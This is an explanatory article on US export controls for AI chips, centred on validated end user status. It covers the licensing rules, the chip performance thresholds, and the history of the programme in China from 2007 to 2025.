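# Validated End User Status in AI Chip Export Controls

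## How export controls on AI chips work

Validated end user (VEU) status is an advance approval that the US government gives a foreign company. American suppliers may then ship listed goods to that company's listed sites without a separate licence for each shipment. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that controls exports of goods with both civilian and military uses, created the status in 2007 and has used it for companies in China and India. In October 2024 it published a version for data centres that run advanced AI chips. People often call the status "verified end user", but the legal term in *Part 748*, the BIS rules on licence applications, is "validated".

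A government that wants to keep certain goods from certain users can check every shipment before it leaves, or it can check the customer once and then rely on that customer's records and occasional inspections. Validated end user status uses the second method. Checking shipments gives officials a chance to stop each deal but delays all of them. Checking the customer is faster, but a mistake in the first check affects every later delivery. The two methods overlap somewhat in practice, because an individual licence, meaning permission for a particular export to a particular recipient, can cover more than one shipment. BIS lets an applicant include a reasonable estimate of everything it will ship while the licence lasts. Officials reviewing that application are still judging a proposed transaction, rather than the company itself, as they would for validated status.

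### What decides whether an exporter needs a licence

BIS runs its controls through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). An exporter's obligations under the EAR depend mainly on what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it and what they will do with it. BIS's *Part 732*, a guide to the order in which an exporter should consider the rules, adds the parties' other conduct, such as financing or forwarding freight for a weapons project.

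An exporter first finds the item's entry on the Commerce Control List, where each entry has a five-character code. It may classify the item without asking BIS, but it is liable for mistakes. It then checks whether the destination requires a licence. For most entries, it consults a chart of countries, where an "X" against the country means that the export needs a licence. A few entries, including those for AI chips, specify the destinations in their own text. If a licence is required, the exporter checks for a licence exception, a standing permission that anyone may use if the transaction meets its conditions. If no exception fits, the exporter applies for a licence.

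Restrictions on end users and end uses apply in addition to these rules. They can require a licence for an item that could otherwise be exported without one, and licence exceptions generally do not override them. Many of these restrictions depend on what the exporter knows. The law firm Morgan Lewis stresses in *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) that the EAR define "knowledge" broadly, to include reason to know and awareness of a high probability. An exporter that ignores a warning sign can therefore break the rules even if it never learns for certain where its goods went. However, an exporter can violate controls based on the item and destination regardless of what it knew.

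BIS attaches a review policy to each licence requirement. The two that matter most for AI chips are the presumption of denial, which means an applicant should expect to be refused, and case-by-case review, in which officials weigh the application on its facts. In *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), BIS kept the licence requirement for exports of Nvidia's H200 and comparable or weaker chips to China, but changed the review policy from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, subject to conditions on supply, security and testing.

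### Exports, reexports and transfers

In the simplest case, an export is a shipment out of the United States. A reexport, as BIS defines it in *§ 734.14 Reexport*, includes the shipment of an item from one foreign country to another. An in-country transfer, under BIS's *§ 734.16 Transfer (in-country)* (2016), is a change in the end use or end user of an item within the same foreign country. A transfer can therefore take place without the item moving, for example when a data-centre company in Malaysia hands its servers over to a new owner.

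An American-made item remains under the EAR through all of these steps, however many times its owners resell it, as BIS explains in its *Guidance on reexports, exports from abroad, and transfers (in-country)*. Some foreign-made products also fall under the EAR, either because they contain more than a set share of controlled American content or because their makers used American technology, software or equipment. The second route, the foreign direct product rule, matters a great deal for AI chips because Nvidia designs its processors in California but relies on the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC to make them. A finished chip can go from Taiwan to a server factory and on to a customer without entering the United States.

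The outcome of a license application can depend on whether the chips would ship from the United States (an export) or from another country (a reexport). In January 2026, BIS eased its review of exports of H200-class chips from the United States to users in China or Macau, but it kept the presumption of denial for reexports of the same chips.

### The control categories and the measure of computing power

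Three labels cover most of the hardware. Entry 3A090 is for chips, including graphics processors and other accelerators. Entry 4A090 is for computers and assemblies that contain such chips. The ".z" items are products that have their main classification elsewhere on the list but also meet the limits in 3A090 or 4A090. A server with encryption functions, for example, may belong under 5A992, an information-security entry, and the classification 5A992.z shows that it contains a controlled AI chip. Without the suffix, installing a chip in a product with its own entry could take the chip outside the AI controls.

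BIS sorts chips mainly by total processing performance (TPP), which combines the speed of a chip with the size of the numbers it works on. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) gives the formula:

**TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length, added up over all processing units on the chip**

"MacTOPS" is the peak number of multiply-and-add calculations, in trillions, that the chip can perform each second. Each calculation multiplies two numbers and adds a third, the basic step in the matrix arithmetic that AI models use. The formula includes a factor of 2 because the industry counts the multiplication and the addition as separate operations. Manufacturers' data sheets normally include that doubling already, so multiplying the advertised speed by the bit length is usually enough.

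Nvidia's H100 shows how this works, with one trap. For the SXM version of the chip, Nvidia advertises 3,958 trillion operations per second at 8 bits, but that figure assumes "sparsity", a technique for skipping some of the zeros in a calculation. BIS counts performance without it. The dense figure is half as large, 1,979 trillion, or 989.5 MacTOPS:

**2 × 989.5 × 8 = 15,832**

Running the chip at 16 bits gives the same result, because the speed halves as the bit length doubles. If the results differ between bit lengths, the exporter must use the highest.

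A chip with a TPP of at least 4,800 falls under 3A090.a, the stricter of the two original paragraphs. The H100's TPP is more than three times that. A chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 also falls under 3A090.a if its "performance density", which is TPP divided by the relevant area of silicon in square millimetres, is at least 5.92. This density test covers smaller chips that a buyer could install in large numbers. Paragraph 3A090.b covers a band of weaker chips. A chip that its maker neither designed nor marketed for data centres stays outside 3A090 if its TPP is below 4,800, and above that level it may qualify for a licence exception.

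TPP can also measure a whole installation, since the scores of individual chips add up. The November 2026 rule on remote access to chips uses a threshold of 12,000,000 TPP, which 758 H100s would exceed. That is a small cluster by the standards of companies training leading models.

### Countries and parent companies

BIS places countries in lettered groups according to the concern they raise. The important group here is Country Group D:5, which contains the countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. The AI chip rules usually add Macau. Membership changes with American foreign policy. *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026), from the law firm Miller & Chevalier, reports that Cambodia left the group in February 2026, after the State Department removed the country from its own list of embargoed destinations.

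The licence requirement for AI chips extends well beyond D:5. The October 2023 version also covered D:1 and D:4, which BIS uses for national security and missile technology concerns, except for countries it also lists among certain close partners. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have extended the requirement worldwide, but BIS never enforced that extension. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026), the November 2026 rule restored the earlier requirement for the D groups and added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. BIS chose those five because it sees a high risk of diversion there, meaning the movement of chips to an unauthorised user, place or purpose. Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt from the five-country requirement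 if the supplier files certain reports.

Location is only half of the test, because BIS also looks up the ownership chain. As it explains in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), advanced chips already needed a licence when the recipient, or the company at the top of its ownership chain, had its headquarters in D:5 or Macau. (That rule writes "Super Intelligence" where earlier ones wrote "Artificial Intelligence", following an executive order.) Suppose a supplier wants to sell H100s to four data centres:

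- A Japanese company's site in Osaka needs no licence on grounds of destination or ownership.
- A Chinese company's site in Osaka needs one because of its parent.
- A Malaysian company's site in Johor has needed one since 19 November 2026 because of where it is.
- An American company's site in Johor can avoid that last requirement, provided the supplier reports the sale.

In all four cases the supplier must still consider what the buyer will do with the chips and whom it will serve.

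### The chain from designer to tenant

Several businesses, often in different countries, may come between the company that designs an AI chip and the person who runs a program on it. A licence application has a limited set of roles for these businesses. The table shows which role each one fills in a typical sale, though contracts vary and one company may fill several roles.

| Link in the chain | What it does | Usual role in a licence application |
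|---|---|---|
| Chip designer | Designs the chip, has a foundry make it and sells it | Exporter, if it ships from the United States |
| Server maker | Builds the chip into a server | Exporter or reexporter |
| Distributor | Resells or forwards the server | Purchaser or intermediate consignee |
| Data-centre owner | Takes delivery and houses the server | Ultimate consignee, and end user if it also runs the server |
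| Cloud operator | Runs the server and rents out its computing power | End user |
| Tenant | Uses that computing power over a network | Traditionally none |

BIS defines the end user as the person abroad who "receives and ultimately uses" the item, and it excludes forwarding agents and intermediaries. A distributor therefore cannot be the end user. Even at the data centre, the end user may be hard to identify. Some owners buy the equipment and lease it to a customer who runs it, while others provide only the building and the power. In those arrangements, the company named on the delivery address may not be the one that controls the machines.

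Renting is a deeper problem because it separates the two halves of the definition: the operator receives the chips, while the tenant uses their computing power without receiving hardware. For years BIS applied its controls only to the operator. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS said in a 2009 advisory opinion that providing computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to the EAR, and it reaffirmed this view in 2014. A Chinese company that could not buy an H100 without a licence could therefore rent one in a third country.

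BIS has since begun to look at tenants without changing that basic definition. Applicants seeking the easier review for H200-class exports must list "remote end users" located in, or with an ultimate parent in, China and seven other places, and the November 2026 rule makes some exports depend on whom a data centre serves. Both measures require suppliers to know about companies several steps down the supply chain. A server maker may know its distributor well but have no direct dealings with the tenants. BIS guidance from May 2025, which Morgan Lewis summarises, treats such gaps in knowledge as warning signs, for instance when a supplier cannot find out where the equipment will end up or when a data centre cannot show that it has enough power and cooling to run the chips it has ordered.

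### Chronology

- **June 2007:** BIS creates the original form of validated status, the General VEU.
- **October 2022:** BIS first controls advanced AI chips, in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022).
- **October 2023:** BIS revises the chip thresholds, using TPP and performance density.
- **October 2024:** BIS publishes the Data Center VEU, in *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024).
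- **January 2025:** BIS publishes the AI Diffusion Rule; in May it announces that it will rescind the rule.
- **End of 2025:** Three facilities in China lose their validated status.
- **19 November 2026:** The rule on remote access takes effect and formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule.

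## What validated status is and how it differs from a licence

The General VEU, the original form of the status, ties each approval to a company, a set of items and a set of places, and a shipment has to match all three. Only China and India are eligible.

The procedure has been in section 748.15 of the EAR since 2007. In 2014, BIS's *§ 748.15 Authorization Validated End-User (VEU)* still covered only this form. By May 2026, the same section of BIS's *Part 748* also covered the data-centre form, which had extra conditions, but the General procedure had changed little. BIS amended part 748 again in November 2026 but did not list any change to the General VEU among the rule's main measures. The details below follow the May 2026 text unless another date is given.

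### Who applies, and with what

An exporter, a reexporter or the foreign company itself may request the status, so an American toolmaker can propose its own customer. They apply by sending BIS an advisory opinion request, the same kind of letter companies send when they want it to interpret a rule. The US government can also nominate a company, but it must then notify the company, which may decline.

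The application must contain:

- the candidate's names, contact details and physical addresses, including every location in the eligible country;
- an account of its ownership, subsidiaries, joint ventures and business, with any ties to government or military organisations;
- the items it wants, with their control-list codes, technical specifications and intended uses;
- the addresses where it will use them, and any country to which it plans to reexport them;
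- a description of its record-keeping and compliance systems;
- a statement, signed by someone with authority to bind the company, that it will follow the rules and allow US officials to carry out on-site reviews.

BIS may ask for more information, but the standard application for validated status includes no purchase order or quantities, which makes sense for an approval meant to outlast any particular order.

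### How the End-User Review Committee decides

The End-User Review Committee decides whether to grant validated status. Its members are the Departments of Commerce, State, Defense and Energy, along with other agencies as appropriate, and Commerce chairs it. The committee has 30 calendar days to decide once all its agencies have the complete application, not counting any time it spends waiting for further information from the candidate.

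Members look at the candidate's record of using goods for appropriate purposes, its compliance with US export controls, its ability to meet the conditions of the status, and its relationships with American and foreign companies. They also consider how good the export controls are in the candidate's country and whether its government supports the multilateral export control regimes. They may decide that officials need to visit the site before a vote. The regulation gives no weights or pass mark for these factors, so much depends on the members' judgement.

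Granting the status or adding items to an existing approval requires a unanimous vote, so a single department can block either. Removing a company or some of its items requires only a majority, which means three votes if only the four named departments vote. An agency that objects to the outcome can appeal to the Advisory Committee on Export Policy, a more senior interagency body that also settles disputes over licence applications. These rules date from 2007, and as of May 2026 BIS had never amended them.

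A company that is refused validated status faces no new licence requirement and remains eligible for individual licences, so its legal position is the same as before it applied. It may still feel worse off, because it has given several government departments a detailed account of its owners and any military ties.

### What an approval covers

BIS publishes the approvals as a supplement to part 748. Each entry lists the type of status, the country, the company, the eligible items by code, the addresses that may receive them, and the Federal Register notices that created or amended the entry. In May 2026 the list contained four companies in China and one in India.

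An entry can list different items for different kinds of site. Applied Materials (China), part of an American maker of chip-manufacturing equipment, has depots in Shanghai, Beijing, Wuxi and Wuhan that may receive certain equipment and software, but not the technology for developing or producing that equipment. Its Shanghai headquarters may receive only the technology. Only the Xi'an site may receive both. A supplier therefore has to check the address to know what it can ship under the company's validated status.

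The status never covers goods that BIS controls for missile-technology or crime-control reasons. The crime-control category includes policing and surveillance equipment. A validated company also may not use what it receives for activities that BIS restricts in part 744 of the EAR, such as work on weapons of mass destruction, although BIS can exempt a named company from some of the newer restrictions on chip-making and supercomputing.

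Whether companies can use the goods for military purposes depends on the country. In 2014 companies in both China and India could use them only for civil purposes. BIS's later version of *§ 748.15 Authorization Validated End-User (VEU)* shows that by November 2024 companies in India could use them for civil or military purposes, while those in China were still limited to civil use.

The company must be both the consignee and the user. It may use the items at its own facility, or at one over which it can show effective control, and it may consume them in use. Any other transfer or reexport needs BIS's authorisation. BIS uses the phrase "eligible destination" both for the two countries and for the street addresses in the published list, which can cause confusion. An exporter cannot rely on the status to ship to another of the company's plants if the address is not in the company's entry, and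 approval in one country does not carry over to the other.

### Shipping, records and inspections

The entry for Boeing Tianjin Composites, another company on the list, includes a category of machine tools, but only those with accuracies no better than 13 microns. If the company orders a tool accurate to 15 microns from an American supplier for its listed address in Tianjin, the supplier can use the status. A 10-micron tool would be too accurate, so the supplier would have to apply for a licence.

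Before its first shipment, the supplier must obtain a certification from the company about the end use and compliance with the VEU rules. The two must also agree in writing on when the supplier will send notices of shipment. Each notice lists the authorised items and their control-list codes and identifies them as VEU shipments. The parties may choose one notice per shipment or one for several, and the supplier may send the notice after the goods. The notices are meant to help the customer keep track of which equipment came with conditions, which could otherwise be difficult for a factory with hundreds of suppliers. Both sides keep the notices, and the supplier keeps the certification and its other VEU records, normally for five years.

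Reexporters must also report to BIS each year. If the tool came from a warehouse in Germany, the supplier would have to report by 15 February of the following year, giving the customer's name and address, the destination, and the quantity, value and code of the goods. The General VEU procedure does not require this annual report from a company that exports directly from the United States, and it does not require any regular report from the validated company.

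BIS periodically reviews the records of suppliers and validated companies, and both must open their records to inspection on request, including on site. In its application, the validated company also agrees to visits by US officials to check whether it is meeting the conditions of its status. These visits are broader than an audit of paperwork, since the conditions include where the equipment is and what the company does with it. However, section 748.15 does not specify how often visits take place or how much notice officials must give, and it does not require officials to count the equipment. The strength of on-site review as a safeguard therefore depends on how often officials visit and what they can see.

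### How the status changes or ends

The status has no expiry date, but BIS treats everything in the application as a continuing statement of fact. The company must promptly report any material change, such as a new owner or a new military customer, even while the committee is still considering its request.

BIS may revise, suspend or revoke an approval in whole or in part. A partial revocation could remove just one item from an entry. Once the government makes a final decision, BIS can publish the amendment in the Federal Register without further clearance from the member agencies.

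Conditions can also lapse when the wider rules change. If an item no longer needs a licence for the country concerned, or becomes eligible for a licence exception, the company no longer has to follow the VEU conditions on it. The ordinary rules still apply, along with any conditions of the exception. The company remains responsible for earlier violations, and BIS can still review the old records.

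### How the status differs from other US measures

Several other measures in the EAR involve vetting a party or waiving a licence, and it is easy to mistake one for another.

| Measure | What BIS assesses | Who may rely on it | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| General VEU | A foreign company, its sites and the items it wants | Any supplier | No individual licence for listed items at listed sites |
| Individual licence | A proposed transaction | The licence holder | Permission for that transaction |
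| Licence exception | A type of transaction | Any exporter that meets the conditions | No individual licence for that type of transaction |
| Entity List | A foreign party of concern | Nobody, as it grants no permission | Extra licence requirements |
| Approved designer and packager lists | A foreign chip designer or packager | Foundries and packagers | A way to rebut the presumption that a chip is a controlled AI chip |

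An individual licence belongs to the seller. For an export from the United States, the applicant must be the exporter and must be in the country. If two American companies wanted to sell 10-micron machine tools to Boeing Tianjin, each would need its own licence, but both could sell 15-micron tools under the same VEU entry. In *Validated End-User Program*, its summary of the scheme for companies, BIS presents this as the main attraction, since any exporter with an order for an eligible item may ship it at once, without uncertainty about whether officials will approve a licence.

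The difference in oversight is especially large for AI chips, because a supplier applying for a licence to export them must attach a purchase order or equivalent contract, and BIS generally limits the quantity it licenses. The General VEU entries list no quantities, so a validated company could in principle increase its orders tenfold without another committee vote, as long as the items and addresses stayed the same.

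A licence exception is open to even more exporters, but BIS does not approve the customer in advance. One example is Advanced Compute Manufacturing, which covers certain manufacturing transactions involving advanced chips. Morrison Foerster notes that BIS kept it in November 2026 while removing several other exceptions along with the AI Diffusion Rule. An exporter using an exception decides for itself whether the transaction meets the conditions, and is liable if it gets that wrong. With the General VEU, the exporter can look the company up in a published list, although it must still check the item and the address. BIS can also withdraw one company's validated status without affecting the others, whereas abolishing an exception changes the rules for everyone.

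### The Entity List

The Entity List names foreign parties under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which authorises a list of foreign persons and end uses that officials have determined to be a threat to national security or foreign policy. An exporter may need a licence to send a listed company goods that it could send without one to an unlisted company in the same country.

In a single action in December 2024, BIS added 140 entities to the Entity List and removed three from the VEU programme, according to the Holland & Knight lawyers Friedman and O'Casey in *U.S. Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing Items, Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2024). BIS published the changes alongside new controls on chip-making, in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls* (2024).

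Most foreign companies are on neither the validated end user list nor the Entity List. A company that loses validated status returns to ordinary licensing, and BIS would have to decide separately to add it to the Entity List.

The lists may also come to differ in how they treat related companies. A validated company's affiliates get no benefit unless they and their sites appear in its entry. In September 2025, BIS issued a rule that would extend certain Entity List listings to affiliates of the listed party. It suspended the rule that November, and *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolonged the suspension until 10 January 2027.

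### Approved chip designers and packagers

The closest American parallel to validated status comes from BIS's January 2025 rule on due diligence by chip foundries, *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). A designer that has a foundry make its chips often pays a separate outsourced semiconductor assembly and test (OSAT) company to package and test them. The foundry may not know whether the company that placed an order is acting for someone else, or what an unfamiliar design is for.

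BIS dealt with this by reversing the burden of proof. It presumes that an advanced logic chip falls under 3A090.a, the stricter control on AI chips, and that its designer made or marketed it for data centres. BIS's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) describes the three ways to overcome the presumption under the original rule: through approved designers, approved packagers, or "authorized" designers that meet criteria in the control entry.

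Suppose a start-up in Malaysia designs a phone processor and hires a Taiwanese foundry to make it. Under the presumption, the foundry must treat the processor as a data-centre AI chip and would need a licence to send it to Malaysia. If BIS approves the start-up as a designer, the foundry can overcome the presumption and classify the chip by what it does.

The approval process is similar to the one for validated status. The company submits an advisory opinion request with details of its ownership, products and any military ties, and agrees to on-site reviews. The End-User Review Committee considers much the same factors, and in both cases a refusal creates no new licence requirement. But the committee will not consider companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or Country Group D:5, whereas the General VEU was open to companies in China from the start.

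The benefit also differs, because approving a designer only helps to settle what kind of chip the foundry is dealing with. It gives the designer no right to receive controlled AI chips without a licence. If the designer's product is a data-centre chip above the thresholds, the ordinary controls still apply.

In April 2026 BIS moved the deadline for designers to apply from 13 April to 31 December, after which an applicant may count as an authorised designer for 180 days. It expected the extension to bring in 75 more requests and 20 more approved designers. In November it narrowed the remaining options for foundries and packagers handling chips from designers that are neither approved nor authorised. According to Morrison Foerster, the options now depend on where the designer or its ultimate parent is based. BIS aimed the restriction at designers in places where AI chips require a licence,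 which now include Malaysia. The start-up in the example therefore has more reason to seek its own approval, because it has fewer ways to rely on another company's.

The effect reaches companies well outside those places. Lee Hyung-du (2026), in *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*, reported for South Korea's *Electronic Times* that the US had sharply cut back the fast track for approved packagers, with consequences for Samsung's foundry business and for Korean packaging companies. According to Lee, the US wanted to stop Chinese companies from obtaining advanced chips through shell companies in third countries. A trustworthy approved packager can still have an untrustworthy customer, which is presumably why BIS became less willing to accept the packager's approval in place of the designer's.

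### Trusted-exporter schemes abroad

Other governments also spare some companies from applying for a licence every time, but they often approve the seller rather than the buyer. Under the European Union's 2021 dual-use regulation, a member state can grant an exporter a global licence that covers a type or category of goods for several customers or countries. The exporter normally needs an internal compliance programme, meaning written procedures and trained staff for tasks such as classifying goods and screening customers. These licences generally last for up to two years. Japan's special bulk licences are comparable, and only exporters with compliance programmes can get them.

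An EU global licence belongs to the exporter, although it may name particular end users and the exporter still has to screen them. A German toolmaker with a global licence could deliver repeatedly to a factory in India, but an Italian competitor selling similar tools to the same factory would need its own licence. Under the General VEU, the factory would hold the status, and every supplier of the listed items under US jurisdiction could use it.

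The choice also affects how easily a government can check on the company it trusts. German officials can visit a German exporter under German law, but BIS has to inspect its validated companies in China or India, where it has no police powers and depends on the host government's cooperation.

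## What happened to validated end users in China

Companies in China were the first to receive validated end user status, in 2007, and have the longest record under it. Since then, the US and Chinese governments have argued over inspections, BIS has changed what it wants to prevent, and most of the well-known chipmakers on the list have left it. By the end of 2025, no foreign-owned chip factory in China held the status.

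### The first five companies

In October 2007, in *Approved End-Users and Respective Eligible Items for the People's Republic of China* (2007), BIS approved five companies with 14 sites between them:

- Applied Materials China, a subsidiary of the American toolmaker;
- National Semiconductor, an American chip company with offices in China;
- Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), China's largest and most advanced chipmaker;
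- Shanghai Hua Hong NEC Electronics, another chipmaker;
- BHA Aerocomposite Parts, which made aircraft parts in Tianjin and belonged jointly to Boeing, the materials company Hexcel and a Chinese state aviation group.

BIS already knew these buyers. In 2006 it had licensed about $54 million of exports to them in the categories they could now receive without a licence. That was about 18% of all licensed exports to China, which implies a total of only about $300 million. BIS hoped the change would speed up deliveries and let its staff spend more time on buyers they knew less well.

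### The dispute over military links

In January 2008 the Wisconsin Project on Nuclear Arms Control, a research group that opposes the spread of weapons technology, argued in *In China We Trust?* that two of the five validated end users did not meet BIS's criteria. One was Hua Hong NEC. China Electronics Corporation, a state conglomerate that made both military equipment and consumer electronics, owned most of it through a chain of companies. In 2006 the US Justice Department had described one of the conglomerate's subsidiaries as a procurement arm of the Chinese military, and the State Department had penalised another for proliferation to Iran or Syria.

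The other was BHA, whose Chinese shareholder, AVIC I, built fighters and nuclear-capable bombers. AVIC I's trading arm was under US sanctions. The Wisconsin Project also objected to BHA's American shareholders, because both had recently paid fines after US agencies accused them of sending controlled goods to China without permission.

The Wisconsin Project worried that a military parent could obtain controlled goods through a validated subsidiary. BHA could order any amount of carbon fibre without a licence or prior review by officials, and its shareholder could pass the fibre to a sister company that made military aircraft. Hua Hong NEC could likewise order pressure transducers, which are used in chip factories but are also needed in large numbers for uranium-enrichment centrifuges. The group wanted Commerce to suspend the programme while congressional auditors investigated.

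Mario Mancuso, the under secretary who ran BIS, defended the vetting, telling the journalist Steven Weisman that the State, Energy and Defense departments and the intelligence agencies had reviewed the five companies and approved them without dissent. Boeing and Hexcel said that BHA had no ties to the Chinese military and used what it received only for civilian work, as Weisman reported in *Some China firms avoid U.S. technology transfer licenses* (2008). Weisman wrote that AVIC I held 20% of BHA, and Boeing and Hexcel 40% each.

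The two sides were partly answering different questions. The Wisconsin Project had shown that companies related to the validated ones had bad records, but not that Hua Hong NEC or BHA had ever passed anything on. Mancuso's assurance was about how carefully officials had examined the companies before approval. Only checks in China could reveal whether a parent later moved goods within its group, and BIS did not yet have a settled way to conduct those checks.

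### What the auditors found in 2008

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, was already studying the subject. The House Foreign Affairs Committee had asked it to review China's progress in chipmaking, changes in US controls on chip-making equipment and materials, and the advantages and limits of those changes. Between October 2007 and September 2008, its staff interviewed officials in both countries and visited the three validated companies that could receive such equipment or materials: Applied Materials China, Hua Hong NEC and SMIC.

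Commerce had told the auditors that on-site reviews were a key way to ensure that companies kept to the terms. But in October 2007, the same month that BIS named the first five companies, China's Ministry of Commerce announced that entities in China could not host foreign officials for export-control interviews or investigations without its permission. It also asked the United States to approve no more companies until the two governments had agreed on terms. The Chinese government could therefore stop validated companies from admitting American inspectors, as they had agreed to do.

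As a stopgap, Commerce used a classified 2004 understanding with China on visits to check shipments made under ordinary licences. These visits required an End-User Statement from the Chinese ministry. The VEU rules did not, so in April 2008 Commerce asked the five companies to obtain the statements voluntarily. Securing inspections this way brought back some of the delay that VEU status was meant to remove, and some suppliers kept using their existing licences to avoid the extra paperwork.

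GAO's *Export Controls* (2008) also describes a lack of preparation on the American side. The committee approved the five companies without visiting any of them, because its members knew the companies from years of licence applications. Commerce had only draft procedures for choosing which companies to inspect and no specific procedures for the inspections themselves. Its export control officer in Beijing told the auditors in March 2008 that she did not know how the inspections would work.

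Few suppliers were using the status. By June 2008 only one of the three companies that could receive chip-making equipment or materials under it had done so. Since the first approvals, about 6% of American exports of such equipment to China had gone through the programme and the rest under licences. Paperwork was part of the reason, but one company also blamed a downturn in its industry, and another was still upgrading its administrative systems.

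GAO recommended that Commerce suspend the programme in China until it had a suitable agreement with Beijing and procedures for on-site reviews. Commerce called the report's premise incorrect. It said the 2004 understanding already covered every export-control inspection in China, and that it wanted a separate agreement only because the End-User Statements were cumbersome. It also said that general procedures for end-use checks existed and that officials had to tailor each review to the company. It objected to the word "trusted", which it said understated the screening.

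The auditors changed their text to acknowledge the stopgap but kept the recommendation. They argued that an ordinary end-use check establishes whether a particular item is being used as licensed, while a review of a validated company has to be more comprehensive. They noted that Commerce had refused to show them the draft procedures, and that its own officials had used the word "trusted", including in testimony to Congress that April.

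GAO had the stronger argument. Commerce may well have had a legal way to conduct inspections, but it could use it only if companies volunteered for a requirement outside the VEU rules and the Chinese ministry cooperated.

### The agreement with China

Commerce's public position had shifted by December 2008. In *Statement of Under Secretary of Commerce Mario Mancuso* (2008), BIS said it had recently carried out checks under the existing framework and that the lack of a special agreement posed no security risk. But it was considering suspending the programme, because the programme did less for trade without an agreement.

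The two governments signed an agreement in Beijing on 12 January 2009 that let American officials audit a validated company's compliance records and interview its employees. The older understanding had only let them confirm physically that goods were in the right place and in the approved use. The change matters a lot for a chip factory, because an inspector can see that an etching machine is still on the factory floor but needs the order books to find out who bought the chips it made. *VEU Deal with Chinese Could Clear Five More Applications* (2009), in the trade newsletter WTTL, reports that BIS had threatened to suspend the programme if China refused to allow audits.

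Reaching that point had taken 15 months from the first approvals. The dispute had also held up five more applications, and BIS had mostly disbanded the staff who reviewed new ones. Commerce had told GAO that ten validated companies might account for 40% of licensed trade with China, but a BIS source told WTTL that the figure would be about 90%.

### Early departures and a change of aim

Security had little to do with the first losses of validated end user status in China. In December 2009, BIS withdrew the status from Aviza Technology's site there. It cited only "material changes", which WTTL's *BIS Suspends VEU Approvals for Sites in China, India* (2010) attributed to the company's filing for bankruptcy protection.

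BIS removed SMIC from the validated end user list in December 2016 at the company's own request, "and not in response to activities of concern" (BIS, 2016). Four years later it put SMIC on the Entity List, citing evidence of activities between the company and "entities of concern" in China's military-industrial complex, according to the law firm Thompson Hine's *Commerce Publishes Additions to Entity List Including China's SMIC* (2020). SMIC was not one of the two companies that the Wisconsin Project had called unsuitable in 2008. The case shows that the government can reverse its opinion of a company and that outside critics may not foresee the reversal either, though the listing does not prove that SMIC misused anything it received as a validated end user.

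Meanwhile the purpose of the controls was changing. In 2007 BIS wanted to know whether a company in China would keep American goods in civilian use. From October 2022 it also sought to limit China's ability to make advanced chips for any use. BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls* (2024) justifies this on the grounds that Chinese leaders wanted an "independent and controllable" chip industry and that their policy of military-civil fusion was meant to turn civilian advances into military ones. On that view, a Chinese chip company can be a problem even if it has never sold to the military and keeps perfect records.

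BIS removed three Chinese firms from its list of validated end users in December 2024, in the same package as that rule. The removal fits the newer aim. It took effect on 2 December, three days before the notice appeared in the Federal Register.

### Samsung, SK hynix and TSMC

The American controls on chip-making equipment caused a problem for South Korea's two large memory-chip makers. Samsung makes NAND flash, the memory in solid-state drives, in Xi'an. SK hynix makes DRAM, a computer's working memory, in Wuxi, and NAND in a Dalian plant that used to belong to Intel. All three plants depend on equipment covered by the controls.

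In 2023 the Biden administration dealt with this by widening validated end user status so that a few foreign chipmakers could receive most American goods, software and technology for making chips in China without individual licences. This permission was much broader than the first entries, in 2007, which had listed particular control-list codes for each company. The purpose also changed, from easing trade with civilian customers to sparing companies from allied countries from a policy aimed at China.

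The Trump administration reversed this policy on 29 August 2025. BIS's *Revocation of Validated End-User Authorizations in the People's Republic of China* (2025) removed three entries, effective 31 December: Samsung's Chinese subsidiary, SK hynix's Chinese subsidiary and Intel Semiconductor (Dalian). SK hynix owned the Dalian plant by then, although the entry still carried Intel's name, as Export Compliance Daily's *BIS to Revoke VEU Status for China Facilities Owned by Samsung* (2025) notes. The rule did not name TSMC, but TSMC said a few days later that the US government had told it that its Nanjing plant would also lose its authorisation on 31 December.

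In the rule, BIS gave no reason for the removals and did not accuse the companies of any misuse. It estimated that suppliers would have to file about 1,000 more licence applications a year, which would take 495 hours in total, or just under half an hour each. The estimate covers filling in and submitting the form but not waiting for an answer, and Miller & Chevalier found that BIS was processing licence applications more slowly on average in 2025 and early 2026.

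### A loophole or a safeguard for supply

BIS gave its reasons in a press release, *Department of Commerce Closes Export Controls Loophole for Foreign-Owned Semiconductor Fabs* (2025). It described validated end user status as a loophole that let a handful of foreign companies equip plants in China without licences, while no American-owned fab (chip factory) had the same privilege. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of BIS, spoke of controls that put American companies at a competitive disadvantage.

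The government itself widened and published this permission, so "loophole" is a strange word for it. The complaint about unequal treatment is stronger, since two factories in the same Chinese city could face different rules depending on who owned them. But that complaint applies mainly to the 2023 expansion, and much less to validated end user status itself. BIS left Applied Materials' Chinese subsidiary on the list, for example.

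The companies and their governments stressed continuity of supply. A memory factory needs a steady flow of spare parts, materials and replacement machines, and many electronics companies depend on the memory it makes. BIS partly addressed this concern by saying it intended to license what the former validated companies needed to operate their existing fabs, but not what they needed to expand capacity or upgrade technology.

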